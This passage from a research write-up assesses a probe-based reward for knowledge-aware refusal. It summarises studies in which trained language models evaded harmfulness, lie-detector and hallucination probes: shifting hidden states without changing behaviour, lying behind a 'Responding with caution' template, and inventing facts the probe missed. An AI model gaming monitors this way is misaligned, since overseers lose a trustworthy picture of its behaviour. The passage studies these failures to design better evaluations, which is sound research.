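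*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the scores that harmful-content probes gave their current hidden states. When the probes stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the hidden states across the probes' boundary without removing the harmful behaviour. Updating the probes after each step made training much more effective. With updated probes for dishonesty, Qwen3-14B's honesty score on a benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

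Even then, a model can lower a probe's score in an unintended way. After training against updated harmfulness probes, one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected models. The behaviour had improved, but anyone looking only at the lower scores might have thought the models had learned to refuse.

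Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, give the clearest reason not to treat successful training as evidence of what a probe detects. Their lie detector was a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, the same form as kalomaze's head. They used it to label pairs of honest and deceptive answers. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its reward to train a language model.

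When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the trained model's honesty depended on the KL penalty, which limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a weak penalty, about 90% of the model's answers were lies that the detector missed. As the penalty increased, the rate of lying fell towards zero, although the detector was no better at catching lies.

With the weakest penalty, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The cautious phrase had become part of how the model lied without being detected. Giving credit for hedging in general could have caused a similar error in kalomaze's first models.

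Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a related failure in a task close to kalomaze's. They trained Qwen3-4B to write biographies of famous people, rewarding detail as well as accuracy, and the model learned to make up facts. Adding a penalty from a hallucination probe didn't solve the problem, because the probe missed many of the new fabrications. In a coding task, a probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Artificial monitors that made random errors did better than real probes with similar accuracy, because the model couldn't learn to exploit errors that had no pattern.

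kalomaze's 100% accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the head would survive training, and surviving training doesn't show that it reads knowledge. The model also had less to gain from fooling the head than in these last two studies, where a separate reward paid for lies or extra detail.

### Training results that would be informative

A training run would be more informative if the questions included moderately famous people, because rewarding knowledge would then produce different behaviour from rewarding familiarity. The experimenter could train three copies of Qwen3-8B on the same questions, with the same limits on the reward.

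One copy would use kalomaze's head. Another would use a script that rewards answers about people with many page views and denials about everyone else. The last would use a reward based on how often the original Qwen3-8B answers each question correctly.

Researchers already use rewards of this last kind. *KARL* (2026) and *REIN* (2026) sample several answers to a question and count the question as within the model's knowledge if at least one answer is correct. *REIN* cautions that the boundary this draws depends on the model, the number of samples and the sampling settings, and doesn't show whether the model's parameters contain the fact. Zhang and colleagues base the credit for refusing on the model's earlier success rate $p$. In their best setting, the credit is $1-p^{0.2}$ before an adjustment for how often the model refuses overall. Before that adjustment, refusing a question the model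 gets right half the time earns 0.13, while refusing one it gets right 5% of the time earns 0.45. With this reward, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

All three copies would then answer questions about new, moderately famous people. A model can become more cautious without becoming better at choosing what to refuse, so counting refusals isn't enough. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how well a model chooses, the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get the answer wrong. The paper estimates it by letting the model refuse, then asking the refused questions again and instructing the model to answer.

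Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 questions and would get half of the 1,000 wrong. If it would have got 150 of the refused questions wrong, it refuses no better than at random and the index is 0. If it would have got 240 of them wrong, the index is about 0.6. Qwen3-32B scored 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. When Pan and colleagues used prompts to make models more or less cautious, refusal rates changed a lot but the index changed little. A rise in the index after training would therefore suggest better judgement about what to refuse.

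For this test, the experimenter should leave out invented people and compute the index separately for each group of people with similar page views, so that a model gets no credit for refusing every unfamiliar name.

If the copy trained with kalomaze's head improved on this measure and the copy trained with the page-view script didn't, the head's score probably carried information about what Qwen3-8B can recall. If neither improved, the head might have failed to reward a usable signal, or Qwen3-8B might lack one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even a model's hidden states often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. But if the copy trained on the model's own success rate refused the right questions about people it hadn't seen in training, Qwen3-8B had a usable signal and the head failed to reward it.
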